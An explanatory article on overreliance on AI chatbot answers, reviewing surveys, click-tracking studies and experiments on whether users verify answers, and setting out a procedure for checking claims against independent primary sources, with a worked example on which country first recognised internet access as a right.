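A web page with the bridge's correct opening date helps users only if they open it, notice that it contradicts the chatbot, and believe the page. Accepting a wrong answer from an AI system is called overreliance. Researchers have studied it by asking people how often they check, recording what they click, and testing whether people who check give more accurate answers. People say they check far more often than their recorded clicks suggest, and in experiments checking often failed to correct a wrong answer.

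### What people say they do

In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). About 95% said they checked its answers some of the time, while 14 people said they always did and 39 said they never did. The 95% probably includes many people who seldom check, because the questionnaire offered "rarely" as an answer and listed steps as informal as talking to a friend.

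The most common checks were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot supplied, and reading what other people had written online. The least common were comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was. People therefore say they prefer checks that can lead them to a source outside the model.

When asked why they checked answers, 59% said they wanted accurate information for themselves, 52% wanted to be sure before passing it on, and 39% checked when the subject was important. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only when an answer seems obviously false. People who check only then will miss learned errors that sound plausible.

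About four in five respondents had noticed a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, and 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge accuracy. But people can report only the errors they notice, so someone who had accepted the wrong date for the bridge would not have reported it.

In the Reuters Institute's survey of several countries, *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI answers to their searches said they always or often clicked the links in them. Another 37% said they sometimes did.

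In the institute's 2026 survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through to the original sources, according to Press Gazette. The Decoder reports 4%, but that is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who never use chatbots for news. The two figures are consistent if about one respondent in ten uses chatbots for news.

### What people click

Records of actual browsing show much less clicking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses web browsing data that Pew Research Center researchers recorded from 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI summary, people clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, and in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

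The true figure for cited sources may be a little higher than 1%, because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary and collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the records and the surveys. If everyone saw the same number of summaries, and the 33% who say they always or often click did so for only one summary in four, that group alone would click a source in about 8% of cases. Many people therefore seem to overestimate how often they click, or to remember opening an ordinary search result as opening a cited source.

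Chapekis and colleagues could not show that the summaries caused people to click less, because Google may show them for questions that need fewer clicks anyway. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this with a randomised experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans used a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of this group noticed no change or were unsure.

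On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked an average of 0.38 links to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose summary was hidden. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page. People whose summaries were hidden reported no more difficulty getting the information they wanted.

In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at about 40% and reported that links inside the summaries drew about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to the 0.38 clicks per search, people opened a cited source about three times for every hundred summaries. These records suggest that people rarely verify the source, although they can, as Google has argued in a legal dispute, according to The Decoder.

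Neither study measured whether people ended up with the right answer. A low click rate is evidence that people check little, but it does not measure how many errors they accept, because someone who skips the links under a correct summary still has the right answer.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to use nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers. The students clicked references most often in ChatGPT, at a rate of only about 12%, and moved the cursor over them at a rate of about 22%. Their average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references were poor. Twelve students are too few for a reliable estimate, but they rarely clicked references even though their task was to judge accuracy.

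In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write short essays using a chatbot that searched the web. Each person had to cite at least four sources, but they opened fewer than one full source per round of conversation in all four source layouts tested. This count misses some checking, because participants could read an extract from each source without opening it. One layout placed these extracts beside the sentences they supported. When answers contained many citations, people using that layout wrote essays that scored higher on an automated test of critical thinking.

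### Judging an answer without checking it

People who don't check an answer must judge it by how it looks. An experiment by Warren and colleagues with 5,151 American chatbot users shows that this helps little. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a houseplant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of the correct 100 mg.

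Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and that of wrong answers at 3.63.

Most of the screenshots also contained an indicator meant to help people judge the answer, such as a confidence label, a percentage or icons representing sources. Participants shown a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77, and those shown a low-confidence one rated it at 3.62. The stated confidence affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did.

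The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been correct. After that, trust in the chatbot depended mostly on correctness, and the type of indicator no longer made a difference. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that people ultimately care most about accuracy. In ordinary use, though, nobody tells users whether the answer was right, so they may never revise their first impression.

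A confidence label could make a learned error more convincing, because a model can assign high confidence to it. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer ("you double-checked, you verified") and said there would then be no need to check again.

The experiment was limited because participants saw a single screenshot, could not open any source, and had no decision to make based on the answer.

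### When people can check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested people who were free to check a chatbot's answers. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions and saw a chatbot's answer with each one. Three of these answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could click a button on the page to open a Google search, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

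The chatbot's answer strongly influenced participants' answers. In a regression, the odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right. For a typical participant on a typical question, that means a 70% chance of answering correctly when the chatbot was right and 23% when it was wrong. Guessing at random among the four options would have given 25%.

When the chatbot was wrong, a typical participant chose its answer about a third of the time if it wrote in a neutral style, and about half the time if it wrote in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" These are regression estimates rather than averages across participants, and they are rough because there were only six questions.

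About 72% of participants visited at least one other page during the experiment. For every question, 82 people visited an ordinary web page, while 63 never visited one. Participants checked far more than one would expect from the Pew records, probably because they knew they were being tested and had a search button in front of them. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited came from the chatbot's own links.

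People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check answers elsewhere. But participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. As in the screenshot experiment, they apparently couldn't tell which answers needed checking. Participants who felt familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong, but those who knew more about AI terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better, although they didn't check more often.

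### Whether checking improved the answers

Yazan and colleagues report that consulting another AI tool predicted higher accuracy, while visiting ordinary web pages did not. The table gives the change in the odds of a correct answer for a participant who visited one standard deviation more pages than average, which is roughly two extra AI pages or three extra ordinary ones.

| Pages visited | All questions | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
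|---|---|---|---|
| Other chatbots and AI summaries | 22% higher | 70% higher | 12% higher (could be chance) |
| Ordinary web pages | 3% lower (could be chance) | 13% lower (could be chance) | 8% higher (could be chance) |

The researchers suggest that people could use other AI tools to verify a chatbot's answer, but their results support this only weakly. The clear benefit appeared when the chatbot was right, and the second AI tool may just have reassured people who would otherwise have rejected the chatbot's correct answer. When the chatbot was wrong, which is when users most need help, the study detected no effect from either kind of page.

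It is also unclear whether the second AI tool caused the improvement. People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but individuals were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted AI more than usual. People who use several AI tools may differ in other ways that help them answer such questions.

The choice of questions may explain both findings. For each question, the researchers looked through search results and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer they found, so participants who searched the web were likely to find the same wrong answer again. Another chatbot had a better chance of being right, because it could compare several pages or might have learned the answer in training.

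One question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but the chatbot sometimes said Venezuela, and a Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela above Colombia. This resembles the bridge misprint, except that several more recent sources gave the right answer. Another question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot sometimes named a species of mosquito. The researchers note that chatbots usually get this question right, so asking a second one would often have exposed the mistake.

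Some questions also depended on fine distinctions. For one, participants had to name the year when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The answer key gave 2009, for France, and treated 2000, for Estonia, as wrong because Estonia had created a legal basis for access without calling it a basic right. Participants did worst on this question, and some may have misread the wording rather than trusted the chatbot too much.

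Web search might have done much better on questions where the chatbot had invented its wrong answers, because a search would usually not have repeated them.

### Earlier evidence that searching and explanations can mislead

Online searches can mislead people even when no chatbot is involved. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (*Nature*, 2024), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked people to judge news articles. According to a summary by Yazan and colleagues, searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. People with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

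The participants in those experiments checked news stories rather than chatbot answers, so the percentage cannot be applied directly to chatbot users. However, someone who looks up the bridge's misprinted date runs the same risk.

*Large language models help humans verify truthfulness except when they are convincingly wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared people who checked claims using explanations from ChatGPT with people who read passages from Wikipedia. According to Yazan and colleagues, the ChatGPT group worked faster and was about as accurate overall, but its accuracy fell when the explanation was wrong.

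This could be a particular problem with learned errors, because the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents often argued for the false claims in detail. An explanation built from those documents would sound well informed, even though every detail in it might be false.

Later experiments to reduce overreliance had mixed results. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave people medical questions and let them consult other sources as well as an AI system. Searching the web made people less likely to accept the AI's answer blindly, but as a group they were still less accurate than people who had no AI.

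Warren and colleagues describe two experiments from 2025. In one, Kim's group found that people who checked an AI system's sources became better at deciding when to rely on it, though they still accepted some wrong answers. In the other, Bo, Wan and Anderson highlighted the uncertain parts of a model's output, which led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones. Highlighting would tend to miss errors learned from training data that a model produces with high confidence.

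### Errors that every source repeats

How many wrong answers a user corrects depends on more than how often they check:

share of errors corrected = share checked × share of those checks that expose the error × share of exposed errors that the user then corrects

Suppose a user checks half of a chatbot's wrong answers and changes their mind three-quarters of the time when a check exposes the error. If checks expose 80% of invented answers but only 10% of learned errors, the user corrects 30% of the invented answers and about 4% of the learned errors. The click records give some evidence of how often people check, and Yazan and colleagues measured the final accuracy of people who could check. None of these studies measured how often an ordinary check exposes a learned error.

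These experiments also do not test an error that the chatbot, a second chatbot and the web all share. In each of the two 2026 experiments, the researchers decided when the chatbot would be wrong. Warren and colleagues wrote the wrong answers themselves. Yazan and colleagues sampled GPT-4.1 until it gave both a wrong answer and a right one, so the model did not always make the errors they used. A second chatbot or some web pages could still give the correct answer.

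A direct test would need questions to which several chatbots repeatedly give the same false answer, with and without web search. The first page of search results would also have to give that answer, while an original record contradicted it. Researchers could then log whether participants found that record, and ask how confident they were before and after checking.

Checking may make people more confident in the error. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they decided what to believe, the most common answer was agreement between sources. One person preferred the web to the chatbot "if multiple web search results led to the same answer". Relying on agreement is sensible only when the sources are independent, so it could mislead someone who checks the travel guides that copied the misprint about the bridge.

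## How to check an answer against outside sources

Ten web pages that give the same opening date for a bridge are no better evidence than one page if they all copied the same misprint. A user checking an answer therefore needs to find out where each page got its information and, if possible, trace it to the original record.

The following procedure puts the quick steps first. Most of the evidence for it concerns single steps rather than the whole sequence.

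1. Write down the one claim that matters, with its date, place and exact wording. A source can support most of a chatbot's paragraph and still contradict the part the user needs. Yazan and colleagues asked which investment firm had committed $5 billion to a fund for India in 2025. None had, but several real investments matched part of the description, and chatbots often named one of those firms.
2. Search in neutral words, without the chatbot's answer. A search for when the bridge opened can return either year, while a search for "bridge opened 1931" favours pages with the misprint. Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched for a false article's headline or web address were more likely to get unreliable results.
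3. Leave an unfamiliar page and find out who is behind it.
4. Trace each statement to its origin by following footnotes and looking for repeated sentences or quotations.
5. Read the primary source, because later accounts often change the wording.
6. Check dates, corrections and retractions. When Yazan and colleagues ran their experiment, Suriname had the largest forested area per person of any country. Soon afterwards, updated figures put Guyana first.
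7. Search for the claim again with "misconception" or "retracted". Pages that correct an error often use such words, and an ordinary search may miss them. Finding nothing is weak evidence, since nobody may have noticed the error. The search can also return pages that wrongly dispute a true claim, so these need checking too.
8. Stop when the primary source settles the matter or when sources with separate origins agree. If neither happens, treat the question as open.

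A second chatbot can suggest where to look, but it may have learned the same error.

### Leaving the page to judge it

The owner of a website controls everything on it, so reading it closely is a poor way to find out whether it is reliable. Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students judge unfamiliar sites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, and official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to see what others had written about the organisation behind the site, a method researchers call lateral reading. They reached better conclusions in less time.

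People can learn lateral reading fairly quickly. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and colleagues tested six 50-minute lessons in high school government classes. Among 499 students, those who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than those in matched classes without them. Moore and Hancock (2022) studied older Americans who took an online course that included lateral reading. Their accuracy at telling true news from false rose from 64% to 85%, while a comparison group's rose from 55% to 57%. The two groups differed before the course, so the 19-point difference in improvement may not be entirely due to the teaching.

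These studies tested how well people judge websites and news, not chatbot answers. Lateral reading will expose a fake medical institute but not a misprinted date in a respected encyclopedia, because the user will find only good reports about the publisher. Learned errors often come from such sources, so the user also has to find out where the encyclopedia got the date.

### Counting origins instead of pages

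The value of agreement depends on the number of separate origins. If the origins are independent,

odds that the claim is true = odds before checking × R₁ × R₂ × …

Each origin has its own R, which is the probability that the origin would make the claim if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would make the claim if the claim were false.

Suppose a user thinks 1931 is as likely to be right as wrong. An origin has a 90% chance of giving 1931 if it is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong, so R is 18. One origin then raises the probability that 1931 is right from 50% to about 95%. Nine more pages that copied that origin leave the figure at 95%, but a second independent origin raises it to 99.7%. The numbers are invented, but they show why looking for a second origin is more useful than opening a tenth search result.

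Copying often leaves traces, such as the same unusual phrase, the same quoted official or the same small mistake. Publication dates can also rule out copying. A newspaper report printed when the bridge opened in 1913 cannot have copied a misprint that appeared decades later.

### A worked example: internet access as a basic right

Yazan and colleagues' participants did worst on a question about when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The answer key gave 2009, and the chatbot's wrong answer was 2000. The researchers found that sources disagreed more on this question than on any other. Participants opened an average of 2.3 other pages for it and rated their confidence at 7.5 out of 10, much as they did on the other questions.

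The claim is true only if a country took some official step, the step counts as recognition, it gave internet access the status of a basic human right, and no other country did so earlier.

#### Three dates from a first search

A neutral search produces at least three answers. *As world first, Finland makes broadband service basic right* (2010) names Finland and dates the right to July 2010. The legal news service JURIST and the digital rights network EDRi also name Finland, in *Finland government declares legal right to broadband Internet access* (2009) and *Finland* (2009), but they were reporting an October 2009 announcement. The Los Angeles Times' *High-speed Internet access is a legal right in Finland* (2009) mentions that France had already made access a human right. A 2011 report to the UN Human Rights Council lists Estonia in 2000, France in 2009 and Costa Rica in 2010.

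The Finnish stories essentially all come from one source, Finland's communications ministry. The Independent's *As world first Finland makes broadband service basic right* has the same text as the first article, including a quotation from Olli-Pekka Rantala, a ministry official, who said only that it was the ministry's "understanding" that Finland was first. The 2009 stories also rely on the ministry's announcement. The ministry is an excellent source on what its own decree requires but a weak one on whether another country acted earlier. Dampier (2009), in *Finland Joins Switzerland In Declaring Broadband “A Right” For Citizens*, wrote that Switzerland acted before Finland. That is only a blog post, but it is a good reason to look up Swiss law before accepting Finland's claim.

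#### Estonia in 2000

The UN report states that Estonia's parliament passed legislation in 2000 declaring internet access a basic human right. Its footnote cites no law, only a July 2003 feature by Colin Woodard in The Christian Science Monitor, *Estonia, where being wired is a human right*. Woodard wrote that parliament had declared access "a fundamental human right" but did not name the law or quote from it. The report and the feature therefore count as one source.

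Other versions of this claim differ in ways that should make a reader cautious. *Estonia speeds ahead with Internet access*, in The Baltic Times, says the law guarantees access as "a constitutional right". A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Telecommunications in Estonia* attributes the declaration to the government, not parliament.

Estonia's parliament passed two relevant laws in 2000. One was the Telecommunications Act, adopted on 9 February. In *Telecommunications Act Adopted*, a summary for a European legal journal, Surkov (2000) explains that the Act listed internet access as a universal service, along with telephone services and public phones. Universal services had to be available to all subscribers at a uniform price wherever they lived. The summary doesn't mention a human right. In *Parliament adopts telecommunications bill*, Donald (2000) reported that the Act's purpose was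 to develop the sector and protect users through competition.

The second law, Estonia's *Public Information Act*, passed on 15 November 2000 and took effect in January 2001. Its stated purpose is to give people access to information intended for public use. Section 55 required the state and local governments to make this information available online in public libraries by 2002. This right to see public records online is much narrower than a right to an internet connection.

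A summary can omit things, so being certain would require reading both Acts in full in Estonian. But Estonia's later Electronic Communications Act, as copied on the Cyber Policy Portal, still treats a connection good enough for "functional Internet access" as a universal service. This makes it more likely that the 2000 law created a duty to provide a service, and that journalists then described this duty as a human right.

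#### France in 2009

The French date comes from a court ruling, the Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2009-580 DC of 10 June 2009* (2009). Parliament had passed a copyright law that let an administrative authority cut off a subscriber's internet access for two months to a year. The council, which reviews whether French laws are constitutional, struck those powers down.

The ruling's reasoning is in paragraph 12. The Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 protects the free communication of ideas, and because online services have become so important to democracy and expression, "this right implies freedom to access such services". The ruling protects people against losing access on the order of a body that is not a court, but it does not oblige the state to connect anyone.

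Later accounts are less careful. A comment published by the free-expression network IFEX concluded that France now regarded internet access as a fundamental right. The UN report stated more cautiously that the council had "effectively" declared it one. In the academic article *Internet piracy and the European political and legal orders*, the right "includes" freedom of access, while the English version of the ruling uses "implies". The French text, *Décision no 2009-580 DC du 10 juin 2009* (2009), uses *implique*, so "implies" is closer.

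#### Finland in 2009 and 2010

The Finnish ministry's *Decree of the Ministry of Transport and Communications* (2009) sets a minimum download speed of 1 megabit per second for internet access as a universal service. An average of 750 kilobits per second over a day is enough, as long as the average over any four-hour period is at least 500. The decree entered into force on 15 October 2009 but applied to providers only from 1 July 2010, so articles give both years.

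The phrase "basic right" comes from a government announcement, Finland Abroad's *1 Mbit Internet access a universal service in Finland*, which quotes the communications minister, Suvi Lindén. The duty covers permanent homes and business offices, although JURIST described it as a right of all citizens. JURIST also gave the speed as one megabyte per second, eight times the real figure. A model that learned the speed from that article would get it wrong, and a user could correct the error by checking the decree.

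#### Testing the answer key

The answer depends on what counts as recognition.

| Meaning of "recognise" | Earliest of the three countries | Record |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires internet service to be available to everyone at a uniform price | Estonia, 2000 | Telecommunications Act |
| A rule sets a minimum broadband speed that providers must offer to every home | Finland, 2009 (applied from 2010) | Decree 732/2009 |
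| A constitutional court protects access as part of a fundamental freedom | France, 2009 | Decision 2009-580 DC, paragraph 12 |
| A law or ruling itself calls access a "basic human right" | Not established for any of them | None |

Yazan and colleagues partly contradict their answer key when they explain it. They accept 2000 as correct if the question is which country first *declared* the internet a human right, but give 2009 as the answer for official *recognition* as a *basic* human right. The legal records don't support that distinction. The evidence for an Estonian declaration traces back to one sentence in a newspaper, and the French ruling doesn't use the phrase "basic human right" either.

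2009 is still the better answer, because France's Constitutional Council tied internet access to a constitutional freedom that year, and anyone can read the relevant paragraph of its decision. But the question is worded too loosely to mark 2000 as plainly wrong. A participant who found the UN report had good reason to choose 2000, so the low scores on this question partly reflect its wording rather than overreliance. A careful user would answer that Estonia made internet access a universal service in 2000 and that France's Constitutional Council protected it as part of free expression in 2009.

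### Which sources suit which claims

| Kind of claim | Where to look | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The official text of the law or ruling, in the original language if possible | Press releases, unofficial translations, and the gap between adopting a law and applying it |
| Medicine | Current clinical guidelines and systematic reviews; the official product information for a drug dose | Retracted papers and superseded advice, such as the race-based kidney equation |
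| Statistics | The table published by the body that collected the figures, with its definitions | Later revisions, and differences in what the figures include |
| History | Records made at the time, and specialist works that cite them | Guidebooks and anniversary articles that copied one another |
| Recent events | Dated first-hand reporting, and statements from the people or bodies involved | One news agency story printed by many outlets, and corrections added later |

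The answer to a statistical question, like that to a legal one, can depend on definitions. French Guiana has more forest per person than Suriname, but it is a French territory, so it doesn't count in a question about countries. Yazan and colleagues noticed that chatbots sometimes overlooked this distinction.

A secondary source is sometimes more useful than a primary one. The report of a single drug trial is the primary source on what happened in that trial, but a systematic review that combines many trials is usually a better guide to whether the drug works.

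### When outside sources repeat the error

Sometimes a source appears to confirm a claim that it originally supplied. In 2008, an American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that newspapers and other publications had repeated the name, and that Wikipedia then cited one of the newspaper articles as evidence. A reader who checked the footnote would have found a real newspaper article that used the name.

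When other sources copy a claim from Wikipedia and then seem to confirm it, the loop is easier to detect than most because Wikipedia keeps old versions of every article. A user can look in the page history for the date when the claim first appeared. If every outside source is more recent, they may all have copied Wikipedia. A source that made the claim before that date cannot have copied it from there.

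Wikipedia's footnotes can also help readers correct an error. Yazan and colleagues asked which animals, other than primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Their answer key listed bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study. A 2006 study of Asian elephants became better known, and many pages describe the elephants as the first. AI summaries sometimes named magpies, from a 2008 study, and the researchers found support for this on Reddit and Wikipedia. Magpies were the first birds to pass the test, so someone may have left out the word "birds". Readers can settle the order by checking the dates of the three studies.

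The procedure fails if the record is missing or wrong. If the town's archive burned down and no newspaper from 1913 survives, every remaining source may derive from the misprint. Even a perfect search would then find only the date 1931. A user who notices that all the sources trace back to one local history site can still report the date as uncertain.

### Tracing an answer to training text

For a few open models, a user can search the training text. In 2025, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which compares an answer from the institute's OLMo models with the trillions of tokens used to train them. Within seconds, it finds stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps the longest and most distinctive, and displays documents that contain them.

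Suppose an OLMo model writes a sentence about the bridge, and OLMoTrace finds the same sentence in a travel guide. The match proves the wording was in the training text, so the model could have learned the error there. It doesn't prove that the guide caused the answer, since the model might have given the same year without it. The match also doesn't confirm the claim, because a user who relies on the guide may be checking the error against its own source.

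A missing match is even weaker evidence, because a model can learn a fact from one wording and state it in another, and a short phrase such as "opened in 1931" may be too common for the tool to select. OLMoTrace is therefore more useful for investigating why a model made an error than for finding out whether it made one. It cannot search the training text of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their developers don't publish it.

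### Retraction databases

A user who relies on a scientific paper can check whether the journal has withdrawn it. The Retraction Watch Database lists tens of thousands of retractions, usually with the reasons. Crossref, an organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly papers, acquired it in 2023 and made it free to use. PubMed, the American index of medical research, also labels retracted papers. Searching by identifier is safer than searching by title, because many papers have similar titles.

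These databases list only papers that journals have already withdrawn. In the sixteen months before *Cureus* retracted its article mentioning bixonimania, a search would have found nothing wrong. They also record the status of whole papers rather than individual claims. A later paper that repeats a claim from a retracted paper may carry no warning, so the user has to follow its citation back to the retracted paper.

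### What developers tell users

In 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all displayed a short notice that the chatbot could make mistakes and that users should check its answers. On its help pages, OpenAI also advised users to verify important information against reliable sources. Anthropic's help pages told users not to treat Claude as their only source of truth, to examine high-stakes advice carefully, and to open the pages Claude cites, because the originals may contain context that its answer leaves out.

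Google also offered a button that compared statements in a Gemini answer with search results. It highlighted a statement in green if Google Search found similar content, and in orange if it found different content or nothing relevant. Google explained that the linked page was not necessarily the one Gemini had used. The button could help users catch an invented answer, which a search is unlikely to support. But the bridge's wrong date could well be highlighted in green, because the travel guides contain similar content.

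Users who follow Anthropic's advice to open the cited pages would catch citations that don't support the answer, which are common. To catch an error the model learned from its training data, users most need to know that several pages may have taken a claim from the same source, but none of this advice includes that.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Nobody can check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite an analysis by Joko and colleagues (2025) in which 88% of the messages in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking. A check is worthwhile if

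chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check exposes the error × cost of acting on the error > cost of checking

Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a ten-minute check would catch half of such errors, which the user would then correct. The check saves time on average if acting on the error would waste more than 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours. If most web pages repeat the error, an ordinary search might catch it only a tenth of the time, and the threshold rises to over 33 hours. That is a reason to use the ten minutes to read the primary source instead of more search results.

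How much a user should check depends on the consequences of a mistake. One person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot's stated confidence to show "how much research I should put in myself", but confidence is a worse guide because a model can assign high confidence to a learned error. For a pub quiz, one neutral search for the bridge's opening date is enough. A town about to carve the date into a stone plaque should send someone to the archive. For a drug dose, the user should read the official product information and ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking the drug.
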